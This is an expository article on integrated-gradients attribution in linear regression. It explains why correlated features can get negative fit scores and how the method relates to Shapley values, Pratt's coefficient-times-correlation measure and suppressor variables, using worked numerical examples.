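# Integrated gradients and correlated features: negative scores and the effect of duplicated features

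## How integrated gradients scores features, and two things it can explain in a regression

Integrated gradients divides a machine-learning model's output among its input features, which may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a spreadsheet. Each feature gets a positive or negative score for its share of the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to inspect neural networks, and tried it on models that recognise objects, grade eye disease, translate sentences and screen molecules for drug activity. The formula is older, and economists know it as the Aumann-Shapley rule for sharing the cost of a joint project.

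Features in real data are often correlated. Large houses tend to have many rooms, and tall people tend to have large feet. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, November 2023), a paper from another group at Google, claimed that integrated gradients can behave oddly even in linear regression, one of the simplest models in common use. According to the paper, scores can be negative, and replicating features can change the order of the scores. How serious a problem this is depends on what the scores are meant to explain, and in a regression they could explain either of two things.

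### Baseline, path and formula

To ask how much a feature contributed is to ask what the output would have been without it, and most models cannot run with an input missing. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore compare the input with a baseline, a second input that stands for the absence of information. For an image they use a black picture; for a table of numbers, common choices are all zeros or the mean of each column. They then draw a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and take the gradient of the model f at every point along it, that is, the rate at which the output changes as each feature rises slightly. The score of feature i is

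IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is just the average gradient along the line, so the score is the feature's change multiplied by its average gradient.

For f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 5. Points on the line from the baseline to the input have the form (α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is 2 + x₂, which rises from 2 to 5 and averages 3.5. Since x₁ moved by 1, its score is 3.5. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. Since x₂ moved by 3, its score is 1.5. The two scores add up to 5. The term 2x₁ contributed 2 to the first score, and the product x₁x₂, which equals 3 at the input, contributed 1.5 to each. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that,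 with a zero baseline, a product of powers always splits in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets 100/101 of the value of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of it.

Integrated gradients doesn't simply use the gradient at the input because many functions flatten out before that point. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* gives the example of min(x, 5) at x = 8, where the gradient is zero even though the function has risen by 5 since x = 0. The same thing happened in an image network that labelled a photograph "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. Gradient times pixel value, summed over the whole picture, was 0.000046.

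The scores depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature scores 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1, because only x₂ changes between the baseline and the input. Both results are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines.

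### The rules the scores obey

The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds because the output's rate of change at each point on the line is the sum of the features' separate contributions, and integrating that rate along the line gives the whole change. Completeness also lets us read each score as part of that change, so a score of −2 is a contribution of two units towards a lower output.

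A feature that never affects the function's output scores zero, because its gradient is zero everywhere. If swapping two features never changes the output, they get equal scores whenever they have the same input value and the same baseline value. Because this rule, called symmetry, concerns the function rather than the data, two columns with identical numbers can still score differently if the model weights them differently.

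A fourth rule matters most for negative scores: a feature's score cannot be negative if the output never decreases as the feature rises and the feature's value at the input is at or above its baseline value. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) proves this by writing the score as the product of the feature's change and its average gradient, neither of which is negative. So if a feature has risen from its baseline and still scores below zero, the function must have been decreasing in that feature somewhere on the path.

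However, the rule does not guarantee that a larger feature value gets a larger score. Chen's counterexample is x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂) with a zero baseline. At (1, 1), the first feature scores 0.25. At (3, 1), the output is higher, but the first feature's score drops to about 0.19 because raising x₁ also moves the line along which the gradients are averaged.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that such properties single out integrated gradients among methods that follow one path. Later work found counterexamples to the original argument, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gave new versions of it based on other sets of axioms. The best-known alternative to integrated gradients is the Shapley value, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the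 whole change of 1 to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

None of these rules involves the data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate this with the function f = x₁ and a second feature, x₂, that always equals x₁ in the data. Integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of zero. A Shapley method that infers missing features from the ones present gives x₂ half the credit, because knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁. Janzing and colleagues regard that credit as a mistake because a program's inputs cause its output, and a feature the program never reads has no effect on that output, however the features are related outside the program. On this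 view, with the baseline fixed, correlation between features can affect an integrated-gradients score of the output only indirectly, through the training that determines f.

### Least squares, correlation and R²

A linear regression predicts a target y with a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and least squares picks the coefficients b that minimise the sum of squared errors over the data. Standardising the variables makes the algebra much simpler. This means subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the column has mean 0 and variance 1. The constant b₀ is then 0, and a baseline of all zeros describes the average case.

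The correlation of two standardised variables is the average of their product. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when they have no linear relation. With one feature, the least-squares coefficient equals that feature's correlation with the target. With several correlated features this no longer holds, because each coefficient measures how the prediction changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed.

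R² is the share of the target's variance that the model explains. It equals one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of y from its mean. Always predicting the mean gives an R² of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. Adding a feature and refitting the model cannot lower R² on the same data, because least squares can set the new feature's coefficient to zero.

### Explaining a prediction

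The first thing integrated gradients can explain is the output f(x) for one input, which gives each feature a prediction score. In a linear model, the gradient for feature i is the coefficient bᵢ everywhere, so its average along the line from the baseline x′ to the input x is also bᵢ, and the score is bᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Any other path between the two points gives the same score, and so does the Shapley value with the same baseline.

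Practitioners were doing roughly this long before 2017. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog describes how they multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value to see which features mattered most in a linear model, and adds that correlated features sometimes produce strange coefficients. Since a prediction score is calculated from the coefficient, a strange coefficient makes the score strange too.

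Suppose a regression predicts exam marks from hours of study, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.6, so the coefficient is also 0.6. With the average student as the baseline, a student who studied one standard deviation more than average gets a prediction score of +0.6 for hours, and a student who studied one standard deviation less gets −0.6. The second score is negative because that student studied less than average, and it doesn't mean that studying lowers marks.

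These scores average exactly zero over the whole class, so a summary for the dataset has to remove their signs. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on using integrated gradients inside neural networks, reports a similar problem. The group first tried to score a measure of the function's size over many inputs at once, but found cases where positive and negative contributions cancelled. It settled on the root mean square of the single-input scores, which gives up completeness.

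### Explaining the fit

The second candidate is how well the model fits the data. Attach to each feature a number mᵢ between 0 and 1 that says how far the feature is switched on, and call the list of these numbers a mask. With standardised variables the masked model predicts m₁b₁x₁ + m₂b₂x₂ + …, and the quantity to explain is its negative mean squared error,

g(m) = −average of (y − m₁b₁x₁ − m₂b₂x₂ − …)²

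Because of the minus sign, a higher g means a better fit. When the mask is all 0, the model predicts the mean for everybody and g is −1. A mask of all 1 gives the full model, so g is −(1 − R²). Running integrated gradients on g from the first mask to the second, with the coefficients b held fixed, gives each feature a fit score. By completeness, the fit scores add up to R².

For the exam marks, g(m) = −(1 − 0.72m + 0.36m²). The gradient is 0.72(1 − m), which averages 0.36, the fit score of hours of study. This equals R², as it must with only one feature. The whole class has a single fit score, which is positive even though half the students may have negative prediction scores. The gradient falls to zero at m = 1. This happens for every feature of every least-squares model, because the coefficients already minimise the error and slightly rescaling any of them cannot reduce it. As in the fireboat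 example, someone who looked only at the gradient of the finished model would conclude that no feature matters.

Both kinds of score use the same method and differ only in the quantity they explain. Setting every entry of the mask to α has the same effect as multiplying every standardised input by α, so a fit score is the average, over all rows of the data, of an ordinary integrated-gradients score for that row's negative squared error. The squared error depends on the target and makes features interact, so one feature's effect on the fit depends on the mask values of the others. Correlation therefore affects fit scores through this interaction as well as through its effect on the coefficients.

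The same distinction applies to other attribution methods. A table in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts them by whether they explain a prediction, the loss on a prediction (for example, its error against the true label) or the loss over a dataset. SAGE, which *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) introduced, explains the loss over a dataset, using Shapley values to divide a model's predictive performance among the features.

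Whether the scores explain the model's output or its loss matters in practice. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) tested both on a model that predicts mortality from American health-survey data. Hiding the features with positive scores for the loss, meaning those that had pushed the error up, reduced the average error. Hiding features with positive scores for the output increased the error, and so did hiding those with negative scores. This is because a score for the output contains no information about whether the output was right. The same is true of integrated gradients, although the experiment used approximate Shapley values.

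Methods that keep the trained model can still differ in how they treat an absent feature. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a version of SAGE that averages over the missing features given the ones present, without retraining the model for each subset. A present feature can therefore stand in for an absent one that it correlates with. Masking doesn't allow this, because it sets the absent feature to its mean and leaves the others with the coefficients from the least-squares fit that included it. The guarantee that an extra feature never lowers R² applies only to refitted models, so it doesn't cover a partly masked one.

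Axiotis and colleagues work in this second setting. They derive fit scores for least squares by moving a mask from all 0 to all 1 while holding the trained parameters fixed. A negative fit score is stranger than the −0.6 of the student who studied too little, because it means that, on average along the path, switching the feature on made the model's errors larger.

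## Why a useful feature can get a negative score: the algebra of linear regression

In a least-squares model, a short formula gives a feature's fit score and shows when it is negative. Axiotis and colleagues state the formula as Lemma A.1 in their paper's appendix. The printed lemma and its proof contain factor and sign errors, but the correct version can be derived in a few lines.

### Deriving the fit score

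The lemma uses different letters from the ones above. A is the table of data, with a row for each example and a column for each feature, and b is the column of target values. The least-squares coefficients are x, the mask is w, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The quantity to explain is minus the sum of squared errors of the masked model:

g(w) = −‖A(x ⊙ w) − b‖²

Raising the mask entry wᵢ slightly raises the working coefficient of feature i by xᵢ times as much. The gradient for feature i is therefore

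∂g/∂wᵢ = −2xᵢ [Aᵀ(A(x ⊙ w) − b)]ᵢ

Here Aᵀ is the transpose of A. Multiplying a column of errors by Aᵀ gives one number per feature, the sum of the errors times that feature's values. On the straight line from a mask of all 0 to a mask of all 1, every entry of w equals t, and the gradient becomes

∂g/∂wᵢ = −2xᵢ [t AᵀAx − Aᵀb]ᵢ

Least-squares coefficients satisfy the normal equations, AᵀAx = Aᵀb, which is another way of writing that the full model's errors have no linear relation left with any feature. Substituting Aᵀb for AᵀAx gives

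∂g/∂wᵢ = 2(1 − t) xᵢ(Aᵀb)ᵢ

The average of 2(1 − t) between 0 and 1 is 1, so the score of feature i is xᵢ(Aᵀb)ᵢ. The gradient's i-th component at the starting point (t = 0) is 2(Aᵀb)ᵢ, so the score is xᵢ times half that component.

The printed lemma has x ⊙ ∇g(0) instead. With the gradient taken with respect to w, this omits the factor of one half and multiplies by the coefficient a second time. The proof also omits the minus sign in its first line and a factor of the coefficients in its second. In the regression of exam marks on hours of study, the coefficient is 0.6 and the gradient at zero is 0.72, so the printed formula gives 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.432. The correct score is half the gradient, or 0.36. These errors don't affect the paper's claim that scores can be negative.

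The derivation uses only the normal equations, which hold for every least-squares solution. The formula therefore still holds when some features are linear combinations of others and many sets of coefficients fit equally well.

For standardised variables, dividing by the number of rows turns (Aᵀb)ᵢ into the correlation between feature i and the target. Write rᵢ for that correlation and go back to bᵢ for the coefficient. The fit score is then

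bᵢ × rᵢ

or coefficient times correlation. With several features the two numbers can have opposite signs, and the fit score is negative exactly when they do. Because the gradient along the line is 2(1 − t)bᵢrᵢ, it has the same sign from start to finish. A feature with a negative fit score is making the fit worse at every point of the path before the end, and not just on average.

### A feature that helps and scores below zero

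Suppose a regression predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, all standardised. Area and rooms have a correlation of 0.6. Area has a correlation of 0.7 with price, and rooms have a correlation of 0.1 with it. The normal equations are

b₁ + 0.6b₂ = 0.7
0.6b₁ + b₂ = 0.1

and their solution is b₁ = 1 for area and b₂ = −0.5 for rooms. The negative coefficient makes sense. Among houses with the same floor area, the ones with more rooms have smaller rooms, and in this market buyers pay less for them. Across all houses, more rooms still go with slightly higher prices, because large houses have more of them. If that were the whole story, the correlation between rooms and price would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. It is only 0.1, and the coefficient of −0.5 accounts for the shortfall.

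The fit scores are 1 × 0.7 = 0.70 for area and −0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05 for rooms, which add up to the model's R² of 0.65. A regression on area alone has an R² of 0.7² = 0.49, so adding rooms and refitting raises R² by 0.16. Rooms are useful by that standard, even though their score is negative.

### What the fixed coefficients do

The regression on area alone has a coefficient of 0.7, whereas the fit score keeps the coefficients 1 and −0.5 even when a feature is off. Written out, the quantity it explains is

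g(m₁, m₂) = −1 + 1.4m₁ − m₁² − 0.1m₂ − 0.25m₂² + 0.6m₁m₂

We can break this down using the marginal gain, which is the change in g when we add one feature to a given set of others. Switching on area alone moves g from −1 to −0.60, a gain of 0.40. Switching on rooms alone moves it from −1 to −1.35, a gain of −0.35.

Each feature's gain is lower than the R² it would achieve alone with its best coefficient, and the difference is the squared distance between that coefficient and the one in the model. The best coefficient for area alone is 0.7, so a coefficient of 1 overshoots and lowers R² by (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, from 0.49 to 0.40. The best coefficient for rooms alone is 0.1, so a coefficient of −0.5 predicts in the wrong direction and lowers R² by (−0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.36, from 0.01 to −0.35. The coefficient of −0.5 corrects the prediction from area, so it doesn't help when rooms are used alone.

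Together the features gain 0.65, but their separate gains add up to only 0.05. The other 0.60 comes from the interaction term 0.6m₁m₂. Integrated gradients splits a product of two mask entries equally, so each feature gets 0.30. The score for area is therefore 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, and the score for rooms is −0.35 + 0.30 = −0.05.

The interaction also makes a feature's gain depend heavily on the order in which features are switched on. Once area is fully on, adding rooms moves g from −0.60 to −0.35, a gain of 0.25. This is more than the 0.16 from refitting because adding rooms also corrects the 0.09 of overshoot. The score of −0.05 is the midpoint between this gain and −0.35, the gain from switching rooms on first. The same relation holds in every least-squares model, whatever the number of features. The gain from switching on feature i first is 2bᵢrᵢ − bᵢ², the gain from switching it on last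 is bᵢ², and their average is the score, bᵢrᵢ. Since bᵢ² is positive whenever the coefficient is nonzero, every such feature improves the trained model once all the others are on, even if its score is negative.

The straight path never passes through the states where rooms help. The gradient for rooms is −0.1 − 0.5m₂ + 0.6m₁, which is positive only if the mask for area, m₁, is sufficiently larger than the mask for rooms, m₂. On the straight path both masks equal t, so the gradient is −0.1(1 − t). If area is fully on from the start, the gradient is 0.5(1 − m₂), which is positive until m₂ reaches 1. This gives rooms a score of 0.25 in the second round of Greedy PIG, the repeated version of integrated gradients that Axiotis and colleagues propose.

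### The same score from the Shapley value

The Shapley value averages over all orders of adding the features instead of following a straight path. In linear regression with fixed coefficients, it always equals the integrated gradients score, so the straight path doesn't explain the negative value.

To prove this, let v(S) be the improvement in g over the empty model when only the features in the set S are on. Let ρᵢⱼ be the correlation between features i and j. When we expand the square, each feature i in S contributes 2bᵢrᵢ − bᵢ² to v(S), and each pair i, j in S contributes −2bᵢbⱼρᵢⱼ.

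Now switch the features on in a random order. Feature i brings in its own term wherever it comes in the order. It brings in the term for the pair i, j only if j is already on, which happens in half of all orders. Its average gain is therefore

φᵢ = 2bᵢrᵢ − bᵢ² − bᵢ × (sum of ρᵢⱼbⱼ over all other features j)

The last two terms sum to −bᵢ times (bᵢ + the sum of ρᵢⱼbⱼ). The expression in parentheses equals rᵢ by the normal equation for feature i. So φᵢ = 2bᵢrᵢ − bᵢrᵢ = bᵢrᵢ, which is the fit score.

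Game theory helps explain why integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree here. *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (Delicado and Pachón-García, 2025) describes how to extend the Shapley value to games with infinitely many tiny players, by dividing the players ever more finely and taking the limit. For a large class of such games, the result is an integral along a diagonal, as in integrated gradients. If each feature is cut into a thousand slices and all the slices are switched on in random order, then when a tenth of the slices are on, roughly a tenth of each feature is on, so the features move roughly along the straight path. Cutting up the features doesn't change the credit for a squared term, which belongs to one feature, or for a product of two mask entries, which both methods split equally. It would change the credit for a term like m₁²m₂, of which integrated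 gradients gives two thirds to the first feature and the Shapley value gives half. The squared error of a linear model has no such terms, but the loss of a neural network can, and the two methods may then give different scores.

Recent software for more complicated models uses the same algebra. In *qshap*, Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) divide the R² of boosted decision trees (sums of many small trees fitted one after another) among the features without refitting any trees. They expand the squared error, which gives a feature's share as twice the target times the feature's Shapley value for the prediction, minus its Shapley value for the squared prediction. In the masked linear regression, the first term averages 2bᵢrᵢ and the second averages bᵢrᵢ. The expansion itself doesn't force a share to be positive. For rooms, the two averages are −0.10 and −0.05, so the share is again −0.05.

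### How far the score can be from the marginal gain

Axiotis and colleagues judge attribution scores by how well they pick out a small set of features that does well by itself. From this point of view, a natural yardstick for a feature is its marginal gain when all the others are off. Their Lemma 4.3 limits how far an integrated-gradients score can be from it. For any twice continuously differentiable g,

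|score of i − gain of i alone| ≤ ½ × max |sum of Hᵢⱼ over j ≠ i|

where Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of g in the mask entries i and j. It measures how fast the gradient for one feature changes as the other comes on. The maximum runs over all masks and all features.

The proof compares two integrals of feature i's gradient. The gain of feature i alone is the integral as only that feature rises from 0 to 1, and the score is the integral as all the features rise together. When the features have all risen to t, the other features shift this gradient by at most t times the maximum. Since t averages ½ over the path, the two integrals differ by at most half the maximum.

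The house-price example has only one interaction, and H₁₂ = 0.6 everywhere, so the bound is 0.30. Area has a score of 0.70 and a gain of 0.40, while rooms have a score of −0.05 and a gain of −0.35. Both differences are exactly 0.30, so no smaller bound could hold in general. In linear regression Hᵢⱼ is −2bᵢbⱼρᵢⱼ, so the bound depends on the sizes of the coefficients as well as on the correlations, and it is zero if the features are uncorrelated.

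Axiotis and colleagues correctly conclude that strong correlations can make scores differ from marginal gains in size and even in sign, but this does not explain negative scores in least squares. The gain of a feature alone is 2bᵢrᵢ − bᵢ², so whenever its score bᵢrᵢ is negative, the gain is negative too, and further from zero. The signs can differ only when the score is positive and the gain is negative. For example, if two features have a correlation of 0.75 with each other and correlations of 0.4 and −0.05 with the target, their coefficients are 1 and −0.8, and their scores are 0.40 and 0.04. Yet their gains alone are −0.20 and −0.56, so turning on either feature without the other makes the fit worse. In the house-price example, the score of rooms is negative because its coefficient helps only in combination with others, and the interaction raises that score towards zero.

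### A dispute in statistics since 1960

The coefficient-times-correlation measure is much older than integrated gradients. Hoffman proposed it in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) to describe how clinicians combine test scores and symptoms into a judgment about a patient. He fitted a regression to each clinician's judgments and wanted weights that would account for all the predicted variance and allow comparisons between clinicians. His relative weight is the standardised coefficient times the correlation, divided by R² so that the weights sum to one.

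In one of Hoffman's examples, the first predictor is uncorrelated with the clinician's judgment but has a correlation of 0.707 with a second predictor, which has a correlation of 0.4 with the judgment. The coefficients are −0.566 and 0.800, and the relative weights are 0 and 1. Hoffman thought the zero weight was a strength of his measure. The first predictor would have a coefficient of −0.566 even if the clinician had never seen it, so the coefficient is no evidence that the clinician used it. But the zero weight is misleading for someone who wants to predict the judgments, because adding the first predictor doubles R² from 0.16 to 0.32.

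John Pratt gave the measure a theoretical basis in 1987 by deriving it from a list of axioms that no other measure satisfies. Grömping (2015) reviews these axioms in *Variable importance in regression models*. One concerns a set of features that are all equally correlated with each other and have equal effects on the target. A new feature that sums m of them and another that sums n of them should have importances in the ratio m to n. Grömping finds this plausible only for uncorrelated features. Another axiom says that rewriting a group of features as different combinations of the same features should not change the group's importance relative to the other features. She rejects it because rewriting a group also changes how its members correlate with the features outside it.

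Thomas, Zhu and colleagues (2008) also explain the measure geometrically in *On Measuring the Relative Importance of Explanatory Variables in a Logistic Regression*. Each feature's term in the regression is represented by an arrow, and the arrows add up to the prediction. A feature's contribution is the part of its arrow that lies along the prediction, with its sign, and the sideways parts cancel out. Statistically, bᵢrᵢ is the covariance between the feature's term and the prediction. For rooms, the term is −0.5x₂ and the prediction is x₁ − 0.5x₂, so their covariance is −0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = −0.05. The arrow for rooms points slightly against the prediction because the model tends to make a deduction for rooms when it predicts a high price.

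Most statisticians have taken negative values as a reason to avoid the measure. Grömping lists Ward, Darlington and Bring among those who rejected it, and agrees with them. People who divide up R² usually expect non-negative parts, and the measure produces negative ones in cases that matter in practice. Zuber and Strimmer (2010), in *High-Dimensional Regression and Variable Selection Using CAR Scores*, describe two severe defects in the measure, its negative values and its unclear relation to the prediction equation. In advertising, where the parts of R² determine how much revenue is credited to each channel, Zhao, Mahboobi and Bagheri (2017), in *Revenue-based Attribution Modeling for Online Advertising*, find the measure hard to justify, especially when it is negative.

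Its defenders don't claim that a negative value means negative importance. Pratt's axioms apply only when all the products are positive, and he regarded a negative product as the sign of a situation "too complex for a single measure". Thomas and colleagues add that some large negative values are artefacts of nearly redundant features. In one case they cite, a feature's share of R² went from close to −1 to slightly positive under ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. They accept that other negative values are genuine.

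By this test, the negative coefficient for rooms is robust. If we add a penalty of λ times the sum of squared coefficients to the mean squared error, the coefficient for rooms stays negative until λ reaches 3.2. By then the coefficient for area has shrunk from 1 to 0.17. A correlation of 0.6 is too low for small chance variations in the data to determine the sign.

*On Variable Importance in Linear Regression* (Thomas, Hughes and Zumbo, 1998) defended a result that Bring had called counterintuitive, and *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms* (Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo, 2018) replied to Grömping. The two sides disagree less about what to do in practice. According to Grömping, today's advocates also treat a negative product as abnormal and advise against drawing conclusions about importance until its cause is known. The same advice makes sense for a negative fit score, since it is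 the same number.

### Refitting removes the negative values

Another way to divide R² is to fit a new regression for every subset of the features and take the Shapley value of the resulting R² values. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed this in 1980, and others have rediscovered it several times under different names. It never gives a negative share. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026) point out in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* that if the measure of fit never falls when a feature is added, every marginal gain is at least zero, and so is their average. Refitted R² never falls when a feature is added, but the fixed-coefficient fit can, as the gain of −0.35 for rooms shows.

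For the houses, the refitted R² is 0.49 with area alone, 0.01 with rooms alone and 0.65 with both. Area raises R² by 0.49 if added first and by 0.64 if added second, an average of 0.565. Rooms raise it by 0.01 if added first and by 0.16 if added second, an average of 0.085. These average shares add up to 0.65, as the fit scores do, and differ from the fit scores only because the coefficients are refitted for each set of features.

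The refitted share also behaves oddly. In the table below, the correlation between rooms and price varies, while the correlation of area stays at 0.6 with rooms and 0.7 with price.

| Correlation of rooms with price | Coefficient of rooms | Fit score of rooms | Rise in refitted R² when rooms join area | Refitted Shapley share of rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.205 |
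| 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.088 |
| 0.21 | −0.33 | −0.069 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
| 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.050 | 0.160 | 0.085 |
| 0 | −0.66 | 0 | 0.276 | 0.138 |
| −0.10 | −0.81 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.216 |

When the correlation between rooms and price is 0.42, rooms add nothing to what area already provides, and their coefficient is zero. As the correlation falls below 0.42, rooms become more and more useful as a correction, but their fit score first falls to −0.069 and then rises back through zero. The score is a poor guide to what rooms add to area because it is zero both when they add nothing and when they add 0.276. It is negative only when the correlation is between 0 and 0.42, where more rooms go with higher prices overall, but less strongly than the correlation between rooms and area would suggest.

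The refitted share stays positive, but it is slightly higher at 0.42, where rooms have a coefficient of zero, than at 0.10, where the model makes good use of them. At 0.42 the share comes entirely from orders in which rooms are added first and stand in for area. Whether rooms should get credit for this depends on the purpose. Someone explaining a trained model would want a feature with a zero coefficient to score zero, as it does with the fit score. Grömping argues against requiring this when the question is about causes, because an important variable can have a coefficient of zero under some causal structures. If building more rooms made houses larger, for instance, rooms would affect price through area, but a regression that included area would give them a coefficient of zero.

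Methods that rule out negative shares can still disagree about what the shares should be. Grömping describes PMVD, a weighted version of the refitted average that favours orders in which the early features explain a lot. It is the only known method that never gives a negative share and always gives zero to a feature with a zero coefficient. In the original example, it gives area 0.52 and rooms 0.13. Zuber and Strimmer replace the features with uncorrelated versions that stay as close as possible to the originals, then square the correlations of these versions with the target. Their method gives area 0.625 and rooms 0.025. Grömping objects that when the correlations between features are strong, the replacements can be far from the features they represent.

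The measures disagree in similar ways on real data. Grömping compared them on a historical dataset of 182 Swiss provinces, in which five features predict a fertility index. Nearly all the measures ranked education first, and most ranked the results of an army examination second. Coefficient times correlation gave education a large share and the examination a much smaller one. The refitted Shapley split assigned a good part of education's share to the examination instead.

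Refitting also takes a lot of computation. A model with ten features needs 1,024 regressions, and each further feature doubles the number. That is manageable for small regressions but not for neural networks, which would need retraining for every subset. Axiotis and colleagues define both the refitted and the fixed objective but leave the refitted one for future work. Keeping the trained parameters avoids retraining and gives them a function with gradients to integrate.

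## When the prediction is explained: features that cancel noise

A prediction score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its baseline, so it can be negative regardless of the feature's correlation with the target. A negative score made sense for hours of study, but it is puzzling for a feature unrelated to the target.

Suppose an instrument measures a quantity y but also picks up interference d, so its reading is x₁ = y + d. A second sensor records only the interference, x₂ = d. Let y and d be independent with mean zero. Since y = x₁ − x₂, least squares gives the coefficients 1 and −1. When y = 1 and d = 3, the readings are 4 and 3. With a zero baseline, the prediction scores are 4 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, which add up to the prediction of 1.

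The score of −3 is odd because x₂ carries no information about y by itself. Knowing that the interference is 3 helps only if you also know x₁ and can subtract 3 from 4. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. It has little or no correlation with the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Hoffman's predictor with a relative weight of zero was a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading.

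The score of the suppressor, x₂, is minus the interference d, whatever y is, so it can be positive or negative. If d is −3 and y is still 1, the readings x₁ and x₂ are −2 and −3, and their scores are −2 and 3.

### Why the fit score is zero

The fit score of x₂ is its coefficient times its correlation with the target. That correlation is zero, so the fit score is zero even though x₂ has a prediction score of −3 in some rows. Because correlation is an average over the data, the fit score for a standardised target is the average of the prediction score times the target. When d = 3, the prediction score of x₂ is −3, so the product is −3 in a row with y = 1 and +3 in a row with y = −1. The products average zero over the whole dataset because y and d are independent. The prediction score describes a feature's contribution to the prediction for one row, while the fit score measures whether those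 contributions rise and fall with the target across the dataset.

A fit score of zero doesn't mean that the model could do without x₂. Let y have a standard deviation of 1 and d a standard deviation of 3. Nine tenths of the variance of x₁ is then interference, and a regression on x₁ alone has an R² of 0.1. Adding x₂ raises it to 1. With the coefficients held at 1 and −1, the masked fit is

g(m₁, m₂) = −(1 − m₁)² − 9(m₁ − m₂)²

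Switching on x₂ first lowers g by 9, because the model then subtracts interference that isn't there. Switching it on last raises g by 9, so the average is zero. The straight path also gives x₂ zero, because the two masks are always equal there. x₂ therefore always fully cancels the interference from x₁, and its gradient is zero at every point.

### A classifier with correlated noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what more than a dozen explanation methods do with a suppressor. In their model the target y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is y plus noise and the second is noise alone. The two noises are normally distributed with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The classifier that makes the fewest errors predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where

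w₁ = α, w₂ = −αcs₁/s₂, α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²)

The factor α only scales the weights to a total length of 1. The ratio cs₁/s₂ is the slope for predicting the noise in x₁ from x₂, so the classifier subtracts the best estimate of the noise from x₁. With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right about 87% of the time, and one that uses both features is right about 97% of the time, although x₂ alone is no better than chance.

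For integrated gradients, the paper prints scores of half the weight times the difference between the squared input and the squared baseline. This can't be right for a linear model, whose gradient is constant. In the interference example it would give 8 and −4.5, which add up to 3.5 instead of 1. The correct scores are

α(x₁ − x₁′) for x₁ and −α(cs₁/s₂)(x₂ − x₂′) for x₂

Even after the correction, Wilming and colleagues are right that the suppressor's score is generally non-zero if the noises are correlated. It is zero only for inputs where x₂ equals its baseline value.

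They also warn that keeping only the top-ranked features won't filter out suppressors. With s₁² = 1, s₂² = 0.15 and c = −0.8, the weights are about 0.44 for the informative feature x₁ and 0.90 for the suppressor x₂. This is less of a problem for integrated gradients than for methods that report weights, because integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline, and x₂ varies much less than x₁. With a zero baseline, the root mean square of the scores is 0.62 for x₁ and 0.35 for x₂. The suppressor's root mean square score is always the smaller one in this model, because its ratio to that of x₁ is |c|s₁/√(1 + s₁²), which is below 1. The order can still reverse for a single input. In the interference example with y = −1 and d = 3, the scores are 2 for x₁ and −3 for x₂.

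Changing the suppressor's units doesn't change its score either. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses a general form of the example in which the second feature is the noise times a constant. Halving the constant halves the feature's value and doubles the weight required for an exact prediction, so weight times value stays the same.

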